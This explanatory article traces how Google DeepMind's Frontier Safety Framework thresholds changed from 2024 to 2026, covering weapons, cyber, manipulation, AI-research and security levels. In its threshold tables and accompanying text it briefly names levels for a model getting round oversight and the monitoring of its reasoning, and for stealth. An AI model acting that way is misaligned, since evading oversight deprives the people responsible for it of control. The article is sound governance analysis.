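# How Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels Changed from 2024 to 2026

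## The framework's versions and what reaching a capability level sets off

The Frontier Safety Framework is a public document in which Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, describes how it tests its most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities and how it responds when it finds them. The current edition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, AI that speeds up or takes over AI research, and misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Google deals with other risks under separate policies. OpenAI and Anthropic publish comparable documents. Google DeepMind was the third leading AI company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the current edition by a team member at GovAI, an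 AI governance research organisation.

To define a critical capability level, the framework's central idea, DeepMind starts from a severe harm, traces the main routes by which a model could contribute to it, and identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current edition, describes these levels as points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A level describes what a model could do without its safeguards, so a chatbot that reliably refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have reached the weapons level. The first edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also counted abilities that a model would gain from any reasonably foreseeable extra training or added tools.

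DeepMind ties its strongest safeguards to these levels, so redefining a level can change when those safeguards begin, even if the safeguards themselves stay the same.

### Four versions, seven thresholds each

Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 3.1 was still the newest on that list on 23 September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, and no later version has turned up. The company was evidently still using version 3.1 in October, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated that month, has separate assessments against critical and "tracked" levels, and only version 3.1 has tracked levels.

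In the table below, thresholds for roughly the same capability share a row. A dash means the version has no such threshold. "ML R&D" is DeepMind's abbreviation for machine learning research and development, the work of building better AI.

| Danger | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 3.1 (Apr 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, help for less capable actors | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | CBRN uplift 1 | CBRN uplift level 1 | CBRN uplift level 1 |
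| Weapons, help for experts | Bio expert enablement level 1 | – | – | – |
| Weapons, lower harm | – | – | – | CBRN uplift (tracked) |
| Automated cyberattacks | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Cyber autonomy level 1 | – | – |
| Help with major cyberattacks | Cyber enablement level 1 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Manipulation | – | – | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) |
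| Faster AI research | ML R&D level 1 | ML R&D uplift level 1 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 |
| Automated AI research | ML R&D level 2 | ML R&D autonomy level 1 | ML R&D automation level 1 | ML R&D automation level 1 |
| Self-replication | Autonomy level 1 | – | – | – |
| Getting round basic oversight | – | Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Instrumental reasoning level 1 (illustrative) | Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) |
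| Getting round monitoring of the model's reasoning | – | Instrumental reasoning level 2 | Instrumental reasoning level 2 (illustrative) | – |

Every column adds up to seven, but the levels changed from version to version. Version 2.0 merged two biological levels into one CBRN level, dropped self-replication and added two levels for instrumental reasoning, which is a model's ability to work out and pursue steps towards a goal, including steps that get around its overseers. Version 3.0 replaced automated cyberattacks with manipulation. Version 3.1 removed both instrumental reasoning levels and added two tracked levels.

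The seven levels also differ in their consequences. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind called the section on misalignment "illustrative only". It gave the two instrumental reasoning levels no security requirement and no rule for deciding whether a model that reached them was acceptable, so only the other five had real consequences. Version 3.1 also has five critical levels. Its other two are tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that DeepMind calls significant but not severe, and reaching them triggers a lighter version of the same process.

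### From a test to a safety case

Before any testing, the process starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might use a model to do harm and how. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind's staff drew up weapons scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. They acknowledged that their estimates of the resulting harm were highly uncertain because there is so little historical evidence.

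Google DeepMind bases its early warning evaluations on these scenarios to test how close a model is to a capability level. Testers give the model "scaffolding" (software that lets it use tools, plan and retry) and, under version 3.1, extra computing time, because an attacker would do the same.

Each critical capability level has an alert threshold below it, which signals that a model may reach the level before the next assessment. Version 1.0 used a "pass" condition on the tests for the same purpose. Version 2.0, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), introduced the term "alert threshold", which still meant a particular result on the evaluations. Since version 3.1, an alert threshold may also be based on expert opinion and other evidence.

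Crossing an alert threshold is much less significant than reaching a critical level, and successive models can cross the threshold without reaching the level. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas quotes, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. Google still kept safeguards in place for cyber misuse.

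Once a model crosses the alert threshold, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the level itself, consulting internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards. But if DeepMind concludes that the risk is still acceptable and the level still distant, version 3.1 allows a plan that only moves the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy and raises false alarms, but it also lets DeepMind adjust the threshold meant to alert it.

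Google DeepMind's plan for when safeguards are not ready has become vaguer over time. In version 1.0, the company committed to pausing deployment or development, or else adding protocols such as more precise tests, so that no model would reach a level without suitable security. In version 2.0, it wrote that a plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention pausing development. In them, Google DeepMind promises not to deploy models with unacceptable risk and still makes further development conditional on adequate security, which implies that a pause is still possible.

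The safeguards come in two kinds. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove any protections the developer trained in. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get out of the model: training it to refuse, monitoring, closing abusive accounts, verifying users, and finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

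The next step is a safety case, a written, reviewable argument that the risks have been reduced far enough. For a misuse level, it might combine evidence on refusal rates, resistance to jailbreaks, the scale of the release and past misuse. A governance body inside Google must find the argument adequate before release.

The scope of that review has grown. Version 2.0 required it only before "general availability", meaning a public release without significant restrictions on users. Version 3.0 required it before any external deployment and, for the AI research levels, before large-scale internal use too. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the internal-use requirement was added because a model that can do advanced AI research may be dangerous while it is still working inside the company. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk"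 internal use, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. It also lets Google skip the full capability assessment for small releases to trusted testers if the governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a level.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council. In version 3.1, it added a section on governance but named no bodies there. The GovAI reviewer calls this section thin because it doesn't explain who may block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

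A model that reaches only a tracked level goes through a shorter process. DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and the governance body reviews that assessment, but DeepMind does not have to write a safety case. Tracked levels also have no alert thresholds.

Tracked levels and alert thresholds both sit below a critical level. Crossing an alert threshold shows that a model is getting close to the critical level, though it may not yet be able to do any particular harm. A tracked level describes an ability that is already harmful on a smaller scale, and because its definition is published, the company would have to change it in public. Flynn and colleagues, in a paragraph added to their post in April 2026, wrote that the purpose of tracked levels is to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner".

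### How often the tests run

Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute combines model size, training data, computing power and algorithmic progress into a single measure. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

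DeepMind also intended to make each early warning evaluation sensitive enough that a model would trigger it while still at least a factor of six in effective compute below the critical level. Suppose a model would reach that level at an effective compute of *L*, and the last model tested, at an effective compute of *E*, did not trigger the evaluation. Then *E* < *L*/6, so the next test, due at 6*E*, happens before any model reaches *L*. The three-month figure works the same way for fine-tuning. The guarantee depends mainly on the tests being sound and on dangerous abilities growing predictably with effective compute, but readers could at least see how large the margin was supposed to be.

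Later versions give no such figures. Version 2.0 calls for models to be assessed "regularly". Version 3.0 requires an assessment before a new model's first external deployment, and again for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind must also believe that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk before it has to retest. On paper that makes repeat assessments rarer, though version 3.1 also provides for quick checks after each round of post-training and for checks on models that are not at the frontier.

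The alert threshold still has to be triggered before a level "may be reached", but outsiders can no longer tell how long before. The glossary of version 3.1 places it "marginally earlier" than the level.

Tying assessments to external release is a poor fit for the AI research levels, because the danger can begin with internal use. DeepMind partly addresses this by also tracking its own rate of progress for these levels, which it can do without waiting for test scores. It does not expect any outsider to work harder than it does at using its models for AI research.

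### The security level attached to each threshold

Most of the security levels come from a scale published by RAND, an American research institute, which grades the protection of model weights by the kind of thief it should stop. DeepMind adopts the goals of each grade and leaves the concrete measures open. Its own descriptions come to this:

- Level 2 is solid corporate security: controlled access, authentication, secure storage of the model, and detection of suspicious activity.
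- Level 2+ is DeepMind's own addition, which starts from level 2 and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states, such as dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and incident response around the clock.
- Level 3 adds measures that stop any one person from getting at the weights alone, along with hardened infrastructure and barriers to copying data out.
- Level 4 adds isolation of the weights, better-protected data centres and as few points of attack as possible.

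| Threshold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (biological in 1.0, CBRN later) | none | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Weapons, tracked | – | – | – | none named |
| Automated cyberattacks | none | 2 | – | – |
| Help with major cyberattacks | none | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Manipulation | – | – | 2 | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automated AI research | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-replication | none | – | – | – |
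| Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2 | – | none | none | – |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | – | – | – | none named |

Version 1.0, in the first column, had security levels numbered 0 to 4, but these were Google DeepMind's own and do not match RAND's. The company equated its level 1 with roughly RAND level 3, and its level 4 with roughly RAND level 5, so "level 2" in 2024 was much stricter than "level 2" in 2025. Version 1.0 did not assign security levels to thresholds, which the company left for later. It also had a parallel scale of deployment safeguards that was not matched to thresholds, and version 2.0 replaced that scale with a single safety-case process for every misuse level.

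The clearest tightening since then is the move from security level 2 to 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The GovAI reviewer welcomes it, given growing concern about insider threats at AI companies. DeepMind argues against going further. For cyberattacks, it argues that automated defence could adapt to a stolen model, so the benefit of stricter security would not justify the lost innovation. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. That second argument is reasonable about who could steal the model, but weaker about who could end up using it, since a more capable thief could pass the weights on or publish them.

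These are recommendations. The company may accept less security if a model is no more capable than public models that are less well protected, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It also says the whole industry must take on the burden of level 4 security.

### The acceptance rule

Version 3.0 was the first to spell out when Google DeepMind counts a model's risk as acceptable. If a model reaches no critical capability level, DeepMind will treat it as posing "an acceptable level of severe risk" for further development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities to contribute much to a severe harm. Such a model still gets the ordinary protections that Google applies to all its models, according to a footnote, but the framework requires no others.

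Because of this rule, the exact wording of the definitions matters. For example, a model might give a small, poorly funded group real but limited help with a weapon. Under one wording of the weapons level, the model would reach it and Google would have to make a safety case before release, but if the wording were slightly more demanding, the model would fall short and be automatically acceptable under the framework.

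Version 3.1 made it harder for a model to pass automatically. A model must now stay below the tracked levels as well as the critical ones, and the rule now refers only to an acceptable level of risk, without the word "severe". The tracked-level requirement affects only CBRN weapons and the ability to evade oversight, because the other areas have no tracked levels. In cyberattacks and manipulation, a model that falls just short of the critical level still passes automatically, as it did in 2025.

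The rule sets two conditions for a model that reaches a critical level. The deployment safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the weights must have either the recommended security level or another that the company judges adequate. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "for example". Google DeepMind deleted that phrase in version 3.1, so the list reads as requirements.

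At the tracked level for evading oversight, DeepMind may also accept a model if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make the ability dangerous. This judgement about the model's character is harder to test than an ability.

For misuse, the first condition also depends on competitors, because DeepMind may consider other companies' publicly available models when it weighs the remaining risk of a release. DeepMind reasons that its own release adds little danger if one of those models is equally capable and poorly protected. A model that fails the condition could therefore meet it a month later, with the same safeguards, because a rival has released such a model. For the AI research levels, DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors it considers.

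## How to tell whether a reworded threshold is higher or lower

Google DeepMind has reworded most of its capability levels at least once, often changing several parts of a sentence together. This makes it hard to tell whether a new wording requires safeguards earlier or later, so it helps to compare the old and new versions one part at a time.

### The parts of a definition

In versions 3.0 and 3.1, a model reaches the weapons level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this causes additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model. Expected harm is the total of each possible event's damage multiplied by its probability. A footnote gives the baseline against which DeepMind measures uplift. Some levels also depend on whether a model has already done something or only could.

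| Element | Example of DeepMind's wording | A change that lowers the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "low to medium resourced actors" (weapons, 3.0) | Counting help to a wider group |
| What the help is for | "high impact cyber attacks" (cyberattacks, 3.0) | Counting more kinds of attack |
| Baseline | "2024 AI technology and tooling" (cyberattacks, 2.0) | Choosing a weaker baseline, such as no AI |
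| How much help | "significantly assist" (weapons, 2.0) | Accepting a smaller gain |
| Resulting harm | "mass casualty event" (weapons, 2.0) | Accepting a smaller harm |
| Could do it, or has done it | "can or has been used" (AI research, 2.0) | Counting ability as well as past use |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body that includes Google, has a similar list for biological threats and adds real-world feasibility. Amazon, for example, sets its threshold where a non-specialist could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, which is more demanding than a single lucky success. DeepMind's weapons levels don't include "reliably" or a similar word.

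The choice of baseline can decide whether a model reaches a level. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work without AI, 60 days with the AI tools of 2024 and 30 days with a new model. The new model saves 70% of the work compared with no AI and 50% compared with the 2024 tools. If the level requires a saving of 60%, the model reaches it only when the baseline is no AI. DeepMind used both baselines in version 2.0, one for weapons and the other for help with major cyberattacks. Since version 3.0 it has compared every misuse level with a situation "without generative AI".

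Some other companies compare a model with whatever is publicly available at the time, so the bar can rise with no change in wording. If next year's public tools cut the same attack to 35 days, the 30-day model saves only 14%, though it is just as capable as before. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI avoid it by fixing the baseline year, at 2023 and 2021 respectively. It also warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible as risks change, and treats the choice as an open question. DeepMind's no-AI baseline also stays fixed, although DeepMind still considers other companies' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

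The vaguest element of a threshold is how much help a model must give to meet it. According to the same brief, all the thresholds it covers rely on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each developer has to judge for itself, and outsiders cannot reliably compare one company's threshold with another's. DeepMind's cyberattack level now requires uplift "sufficient" to produce additional expected harm at severe scale, so the amount of help required depends mainly on how much harm counts as "severe".

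The weapons threshold also depends on "reference scenarios" that DeepMind does not list in the framework. DeepMind could add or remove a scenario and move the threshold without editing the definition, and comparing wordings would not reveal the change.

### The comparison test

A reader can compare two wordings by imagining every model that could be built and sorting the models by which wording they meet.

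- The new wording lowers the bar if every model that met the old one also meets the new one, and some other models do too.
- It raises the bar if every model that meets the new one also met the old one, and some models that used to qualify no longer do.
- The two wordings cannot be ordered if each covers at least one model that the other leaves out.

If exactly the same models qualify, the rewording changed nothing except the prose.

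In an invented example, a company worried about forgery sets a threshold that a model reaches if it "can help an untrained person forge a passport that passes an officer's inspection at least half the time". Without a model's help, such a person almost never succeeds. The company tests three models. With model P, an untrained person fools an officer in 60% of attempts, but fools both the officer and an electronic gate in only 10%. With model Q the figures are 40% and 35%, and with model R they are 80% and 70%.

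| Wording | P | Q | R | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, at least half the time (original) | reached | not reached | reached | – |
| Officer, at least a quarter of the time | reached | reached | reached | lower |
| Officer and gate, at least half the time | not reached | not reached | reached | higher |
| Officer and gate, at least a quarter of the time | not reached | reached | reached | cannot be ordered |

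Cutting the success rate to a quarter lowers the threshold, because anyone who succeeds half the time also succeeds a quarter of the time. Adding the gate raises it, because a passport that passes both checks must pass the officer. In the last row, the company has made both changes. Model P meets the original wording but not the new one, and model Q meets the new wording but not the original, which is enough to show that the two wordings cannot be ordered. A few examples cannot prove that a threshold went down or up, though, since some untested model might break the pattern. Proving that takes an argument from the meaning of the words, like the one about the officer and the gate.

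Changing who gets the help also often makes it unclear whether a threshold is higher or lower. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that helps a trained biologist design gene-editing experiments, which could be dangerous in expert hands. A beginner might get nothing from it. Another model might teach a beginner what every biologist already knows. If a company replaced "beginner" with "expert" in its definition, the threshold would cover the first model but no longer cover the second.

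When two wordings cannot be ranked as higher or lower, the effect on when safeguards apply depends on which ability models develop first. If models learn to fool officers years before they learn to fool gates, the last wording in the table will delay safeguards. People who agree on what the wordings mean can still disagree about which ability will come first.

The same test applies to mergers and deletions. When a company merges two levels into one, the fair comparison is between the models that meet the new level and all the models that met either of the old ones. Unless another level covers the same models, deleting a level is the extreme case of raising its threshold, because no model can reach it any more.

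It is harder to tell whether a threshold has moved up or down when the wording is vague. If "significantly" becomes "substantially", we can't tell which is higher until someone specifies how much each word means. Dropping a number, as DeepMind has done in several levels, allows both stricter and looser readings. In these cases the test can only give a conditional answer, such as "higher, if 'severe' means more than a mass casualty event".

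### What counts as severe

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind defined its levels as points at which a model may pose "heightened risk", without saying how bad the harm had to be. Version 2.0 changed this to heightened risk "of severe harm", and versions 3.0 and 3.1 kept that phrase. Read literally, the new wording sets a higher threshold, because it excludes heightened risks of lesser harm. The practical effect was smaller than this suggests, because several levels in version 1.0 already specified serious consequences. The one for biological amateurs mentioned "severe harm", and the one for help with cyberattacks gave the disruption of critical national infrastructure as an example. DeepMind also introduced the whole document as a response to severe risks.

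A larger change came when Google DeepMind wrote severity into the misuse levels. In version 3.0, the three misuse levels, for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, all end in nearly the same words, "additional expected harm at severe scale", and version 3.1 keeps this wording. The levels for AI research have no such phrase. Google DeepMind explained in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the dangers of AI research were too abstract and new for it to model their effects in numbers. It set those levels "in a holistic sense" at points where it saw a need for stronger safeguards.

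For misuse, the additional expected harm from one kind of attack is (*n*₁ − *n*₀) × *d*, where *n*₀ is the number of attacks expected in a year without generative AI, *n*₁ is the number expected once people have the model, and *d* is the deaths per attack. The total is the sum over all kinds of attack. The next table shows three imaginary models, each of which affects only one kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Deaths per attack | Attacks a year, before → after | Additional expected deaths a year | If severe starts at 50 | If severe starts at 100 |
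|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,000 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 60 | reached | not reached |
| Small and frequent | 3 | 10 → 40 | 90 | reached | not reached |
| Catastrophic and rare | 100,000 | 0.0001 → 0.0003 | 20 | not reached | not reached |

Moving the cut-off from 50 to 100 changes the verdict on two of the three models. A different period or a small error in the inputs can also change the verdict. Over two years, the large attack adds 120 expected deaths instead of 60, so it would clear the higher cut-off as well. If the model doubles the yearly chance of a large attack instead of quadrupling it, the additional harm falls to 20. DeepMind gives neither a cut-off nor a period in any version of the framework.

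The phrase "severe scale" is also ambiguous, and this matters more than the exact cut-off. It could describe the expected total, as in the table, or the size of a single attack. On the second reading, a model reaches the level when it makes a severe attack noticeably more likely. If severe means more than 50 deaths in one attack, the model behind the rare catastrophe now qualifies, and the one behind the small, frequent attacks does not. The two readings therefore cannot be ordered by the comparison test.

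SB 53, California's frontier AI law, as enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. It gives numbers for the harm but not for what makes a risk "material", so whether an extra two chances in 10,000 a year would qualify remains a matter of judgement. The figures apply to the duties in that law, and DeepMind has not adopted them as its meaning of "severe".

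Europe's definition of harm is broader. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for developers, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The August 2025 version, in METR's wording rather than the Code's, counts a risk as systemic if it could plausibly cause large-scale damage to people's health and safety, security, basic rights or society as a whole. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and it includes damage to rights and institutions that the California figures would leave out. That breadth could decide whether a model counts as dangerous because of large-scale manipulation, which may kill nobody.

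### Significant but not severe

The missing number matters more in version 3.1, because Google DeepMind now needs a boundary on each side of "significant". Its tracked weapons level covers models that create a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The upper boundary determines whether Google must write a safety case or may use the shorter process, and the lower one determines whether the framework requires anything extra.

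*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI review, objects that the tracked and critical weapons levels differ only in these two words, and that the company never explains how the levels differ in practice. The objection is sound, although the critical level also refers to additional *expected* harm, while the tracked level refers to a risk of attacks that could do a certain amount of damage, which suggests a measure of the size of the attack itself.

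This second difference could leave a gap. The imaginary model raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000 people from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. If "severe" describes the expected total, 20 additional deaths a year may fall short of the critical level. But nobody would call an attack that kills 100,000 people "significant but not severe", so, read literally, the tracked level doesn't cover this case either. DeepMind surely doesn't intend this, and its glossary describes tracked levels simply as capturing a lower level of risk. Its evaluators would probably settle such a case sensibly, but they would have to rely on their own judgement because the definitions don't help.

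### From "conservative" to "sharpened"

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it had selected its critical capability levels (CCLs) "to be conservative" and that it was unclear to what extent reaching one would lead to real-world harm. A conservative level is one that models reach before they are dangerous, so safeguards are in place before they are needed. The remark is not in version 3.0, where Google DeepMind applies the idea of conservatism only to its tests, which have to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own staff to draw out a model's abilities.

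Google DeepMind presented the change as an improvement. Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance, and that the company would keep applying safeguards before models reached the levels. Two months later, in its Gemini 3 Pro report, the company said its assessments now looked more directly at expected real-world harm, whereas earlier ones had concentrated on "model capability in isolation".

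There is a reasonable case for removing the safety margin from a level's definition. A level that models reach without making anyone more dangerous costs money to enforce and can get in the way of legitimate users, such as biologists asking ordinary questions. If every new model reaches it, staff may also stop taking it seriously. But the margin then has to come from somewhere else, mainly from alert thresholds, and DeepMind no longer publishes how far these are from the level.

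One case suggests that the change had practical effects. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, assessed before version 3.0, reached the alert threshold for weapons. DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The later Gemini 3 Pro, assessed under version 3.0, did not reach even the alert threshold, which DeepMind attributed to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Weaker knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments and did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark about cloning DNA. Still, the comparison is not clean, because these are different models and DeepMind has not published a verdict on either one under both sets of rules.

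DeepMind still has the doubt behind the deleted remark. In the same report, it calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where an attacker would need practical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. DeepMind has tied its misuse levels more closely to real-world harm, but it is still unsure how to infer that harm from test results.

### Words or numbers

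Verbal thresholds are normal in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers the policies of twelve developers, lists capability thresholds as the first component they share. The Frontier Model Forum sets out the alternatives:

- A capability threshold names an ability, such as designing a new pathogen without human help. Testers can measure abilities more easily than risks, but an ability is only indirect evidence of danger.
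- A compute threshold limits the computing power that goes into training. It is simple to check, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger.
- An outcome-based threshold describes a threat, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and measures how much a model would contribute. This is closer to real harm, if the developer can write realistic scenarios and cover enough of them.
- A risk threshold puts a number on the unacceptable likelihood and severity of a harm. It measures risk directly, but the estimates behind it are too uncertain for developers to apply it reliably.

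DeepMind's first levels were close to pure capability thresholds. Since version 3.0, its misuse levels have combined the scenarios of an outcome-based threshold with the expected harm of a risk threshold, but they do not put a number on that harm. This makes them harder to test than the older levels. Outsiders also lack the figure that a risk threshold would give them to check the company's conclusion against.

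Uncertainty is the best argument for defining thresholds in words rather than numbers. DeepMind acknowledges that its risk assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and a precise figure could make a guess look like a measurement. The evidence is also too varied to reduce to one score. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider several evaluations together, because a single one is unlikely to be conclusive. For cyber security, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds "can be challenging", although every member company now has a framework that covers cyber threats.

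Some thresholds are also vague because companies keep the details secret. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared several companies' thresholds and noted that Anthropic shares its list of specific weapons-related abilities that worry it only with selected organisations. Meta withholds the details of how its threat scenarios would unfold, for security reasons. A fully specified weapons threshold could amount to a list of what an attacker most needs help with.

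The same comparison shows how numerical thresholds can go wrong. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the tests could check these figures, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied them to any threat scenario or particular safeguards. The first figure measures how often a model refuses, which depends on its safeguards, whereas DeepMind's levels describe what a model could do without safeguards.

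The institute classed DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks as qualitative and noted that the company does not publish the analysis behind them. It contrasted this with a requirement in the EU's Code, which it summarized as calling for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. A measurable threshold does not have to be a number, but two careful people applying it should get the same answer. "Severe scale" fails that test, as the table of imaginary attacks shows. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to adopt thresholds that are "quantitative and risk-tied". xAI's thresholds had numbers, but the numbers were not tied to risk.

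Companies would not need a precise estimate of harm to use a published cut-off, so uncertainty is a weaker objection to publishing one than it may seem. Suppose DeepMind defined "severe" as 50 or more additional expected deaths a year, and its staff estimated a model's effect at somewhere between 5 and 500. They could not say that the model was below the level. DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro already covers this situation, saying that when the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. With a published cut-off, outsiders could see when that rule should apply, and they could also see if DeepMind later raised the cut-off from 50 to 500. Today the company could make the same change in its working assumptions without changing the framework's text.

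## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Since 2024 Google DeepMind has written five thresholds for help with weapons. The table splits each one into its parts, with the company's words in quotation marks. The critical level has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.1, so it has one column.

| Part | 1.0, amateur level | 1.0, expert level | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1, critical level | 3.1, tracked level |
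|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "a non-expert" | "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" | "a low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" | the same |
| Kind of weapon | known biological | novel biological | any CBRN | any CBRN, in "reference scenarios" | the same |
| Kind of help | "significantly enabling" development | "significantly enabling" development | "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "uplift" | "uplift" |
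| Baseline | "other means" | none stated | no generative AI | no generative AI | no generative AI |
| Outcome | more ability to cause "severe harm" | possible "incident of high severity" | much more ability to cause "a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "material risk" of attacks doing "significant but not severe harm" |

### Two biological levels in 2024

The two levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* addressed different concerns. For the amateur level, DeepMind reasoned that many biological threats are inaccessible to non-experts because they don't know how harmful the threats are or how to acquire and misuse them. A chatbot that supplied this knowledge, by suggesting plausible attacks or giving detailed instructions, could expose society to more "fatal attacks by malicious amateurs".

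Very few biological agents could do exceptional harm. The expert level addressed DeepMind's worry that a model might help a trained scientist enhance one of them or discover another just as dangerous. In its reasoning, DeepMind mentioned an "attack or accident", so it was concerned about careless laboratories as well as malicious ones.

Read literally, the two levels did not cover an amateur who gets help with a novel agent or an expert who gets help with a known one. The amateur case hardly matters, because a model that could guide an amateur to a novel agent could almost certainly do the same for a known one. The expert case is more serious. DeepMind presumably assumed that a PhD biologist doesn't need a chatbot's help with known agents, but a plant geneticist may know very little about dangerous microbes.

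The 2024 framework set no Critical Capability Level for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepMind called them "potential candidates for inclusion" and wrote that its existing model evaluations covered them. So for the nine months until version 2.0, the company tested for these dangers, but the framework set no consequences for a bad result.

### One level for four kinds of weapon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced the two biological levels with a single level. A model reached this level if it could significantly help a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, which are laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses, and thereby substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

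Two parts of the new wording made the level easier to reach. The level now covered all four kinds of weapon, so a model that was dangerous only in chemistry could reach it. The new wording also compared the model with having no generative AI at all. Version 1.0 had compared it with "other means", which could be read as only textbooks and search engines or as including rival chatbots. On the broader reading, a model no better than its competitors would not have reached the level.

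Two other parts of the definition raised the threshold. First, the harm had to be a mass casualty event. Most people would call an attack that kills three people severe, but few would call it a mass casualty event. DeepMind's example of a possible cause was "a self-replicating CBRN agent", which suggests a focus on contagious disease rather than most chemical attacks. Second, the model had to help with scientific protocols. In 2024 DeepMind had counted suggesting attack strategies as a way of enabling amateurs, but planning an attack is not a laboratory procedure, so a model that was good only at planning would no longer clearly qualify.

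The change of actor can't be called a higher or lower threshold, because DeepMind sorted people by expertise in version 1.0 and by resources in version 2.0. DeepMind doesn't define "low-resourced" or "medium resourced", even in the glossary of version 3.1, so the "probably" entries below are interpretations.

| Who gets the help | Counts in 1.0? | Counts in 2.0? | Counts in 3.0 and 3.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
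| Amateur with little money | yes, for known agents | yes | yes |
| Rich sect without scientists | yes, for known agents | probably not | unclear |
| Lone PhD biologist with little money | yes, for novel agents | yes | yes |
| PhD team with a modest laboratory | yes, for novel agents | probably not | probably |
| State weapons programme | yes, for novel agents | no | no |

Version 2.0 broadened coverage of lone biologists by also counting help with known agents, but it removed coverage of state programmes entirely. Each version therefore covers some models that the other leaves out, so neither version's weapons thresholds are simply stricter.

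### From ability to expected harm

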